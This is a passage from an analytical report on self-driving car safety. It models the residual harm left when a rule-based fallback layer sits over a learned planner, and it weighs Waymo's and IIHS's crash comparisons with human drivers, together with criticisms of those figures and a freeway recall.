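For the first kind, a company should test the complete planner, the learned part alone and the rule layer's fallback alone in the same simulated scenes. SafetyNet's published comparison does not include the fallback alone. If the fallback alone has as few collisions as the complete planner, the learned part contributes comfort and progress but no extra safety. If the fallback has more collisions, the learned part avoids some dangers before the rules have to act.

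Intervention rates should be reported with a version history. If interventions fall from 50 to 5 per 1,000 miles over a year, the learned part may have improved, or somebody may have raised the braking assumed in the rules from 4 to 6 m/s². Engineers can find out by replaying the old recordings with the new rules and the new recordings with the old rules.

Testing can also detect a change in the rate of near misses sooner than a change in the rate of collisions. With its rules on, SafetyNet had about ten times as many near misses as collisions, so detecting a change would take roughly a tenth of the distance.

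### An estimate of the remaining harm

A simple formula combines these quantities:

residual harm = *r*[(1 − *c*) + *cm*] + *n*

The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Harmful events the learned part would cause without rules | 100 per million miles |
| *c* | Share of those events that a sufficiently strict rule covers | 0.9 |
| *m* | Share of covered events that the rule layer still fails to prevent | 0.05 |
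| *n* | New harmful events that the rule layer causes | 2 per million miles |

No rule covers 10 of the 100 events, and the rule layer misses 4.5 of the other 90. False or harmful interventions add 2, bringing the total to 16.5 events per million miles. The rule layer therefore removes more than four-fifths of the harm, and most of what remains comes from habits that no rule covers.

Changing one value at a time shows where further work would help, and which mistakes would be costly.

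| Change | Residual harm |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5 |
| The rule layer never misses a covered event | 12.0 |
| Rules cover 95% of events instead of 90% | 11.8 |
| Shared perception raises the miss rate to 30% | 39.0 |
| A threshold is too loose to stop 30 of the covered events | 45.0 |

Covering five more events in every hundred reduces harm slightly more than making the existing rules perfect. The last row illustrates the relocation claim with a case where tailgating causes 30 of the 100 events and the rules accept a 15 m gap that the car can't safely keep. Those events are no longer covered, so coverage (*c*) falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the harm nearly triples, although the number of rules and the breach count stay the same. An assessor who estimates coverage by counting rules would therefore miss the drop in coverage.

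A single learned system has no rule layer, so its residual harm is its own value of *r*. It would cause less harm than the layered planner here if better training brought *r* below 16.5. With the same *c*, *m* and *n*, the rule layer prevents 85.5% of the learned part's harm and adds 2 events of its own, so it does more harm than good once *r* drops below about 2.3. At that point, it might be better to reduce false interventions than to remove the layer, since the layer also guards against errors that retraining could introduce.

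The formula treats all events as equally serious, so an assessor should apply it separately to fatal crashes and minor scrapes. Its values are also hard to measure. SafetyNet reduced simulated collisions by 95%, for instance, but that figure gives only the combined effect of coverage, misses and new harm.

### Fleet crash data

Waymo has published the largest comparison with human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes involving those cars, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

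| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar pattern in older data, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. The overall rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower in San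 Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo had provided its driverless mileage.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's complete system injures fewer people than average drivers do on the streets it serves. They don't show how much of that is due to the rule layer, because a Waymo car also differs from a human driver in its sensors, constant attention and learned planner, which might account for most of the improvement. To isolate the layer's effect, Waymo would have to compare the same planner with and without it, which it can do safely only in simulation.

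The crash type closest to the car-following scene shows a smaller improvement. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries against a benchmark of 169, a reduction of 48%. At intersections, it had 15 against a benchmark of 404. Many of the 88 may be cases in which a human driver hit the Waymo from behind, which the car can do little to prevent, but the figure also includes any in which the Waymo hit the vehicle in front. An assessor should ask for separate counts, because crashes into the vehicle ahead test the car's following distance, while crashes from behind may reveal unnecessary braking.

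Fleet totals are also slow to reveal a new fault. The serious-injury figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers. If a software release doubled Waymo's rate, the fleet would still have only about one serious crash every 45 million miles, and the average would barely change. A fault that makes the following distance too short only when brakes are wet could go unnoticed for even longer.

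The Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), a podcast episode from an American consumer group, relays the criticism that Waymo's statistics rely on outdated configurations and leave out crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The claim about omitted crashes doesn't fit the current figures, which show 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The claim about outdated configurations is stronger, because the totals pool miles from several years of software, including miles driven before the August 2025 release that introduced the school-bus fault.

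The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. The recall that followed in November 2026 covered 4,488 robotaxis (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). A regulator could reasonably allow the service on city streets based on the crash record and still keep the cars off freeways. For a new software release, the regulator would also need the layer-by-layer evidence, because the crash record mostly describes earlier versions.
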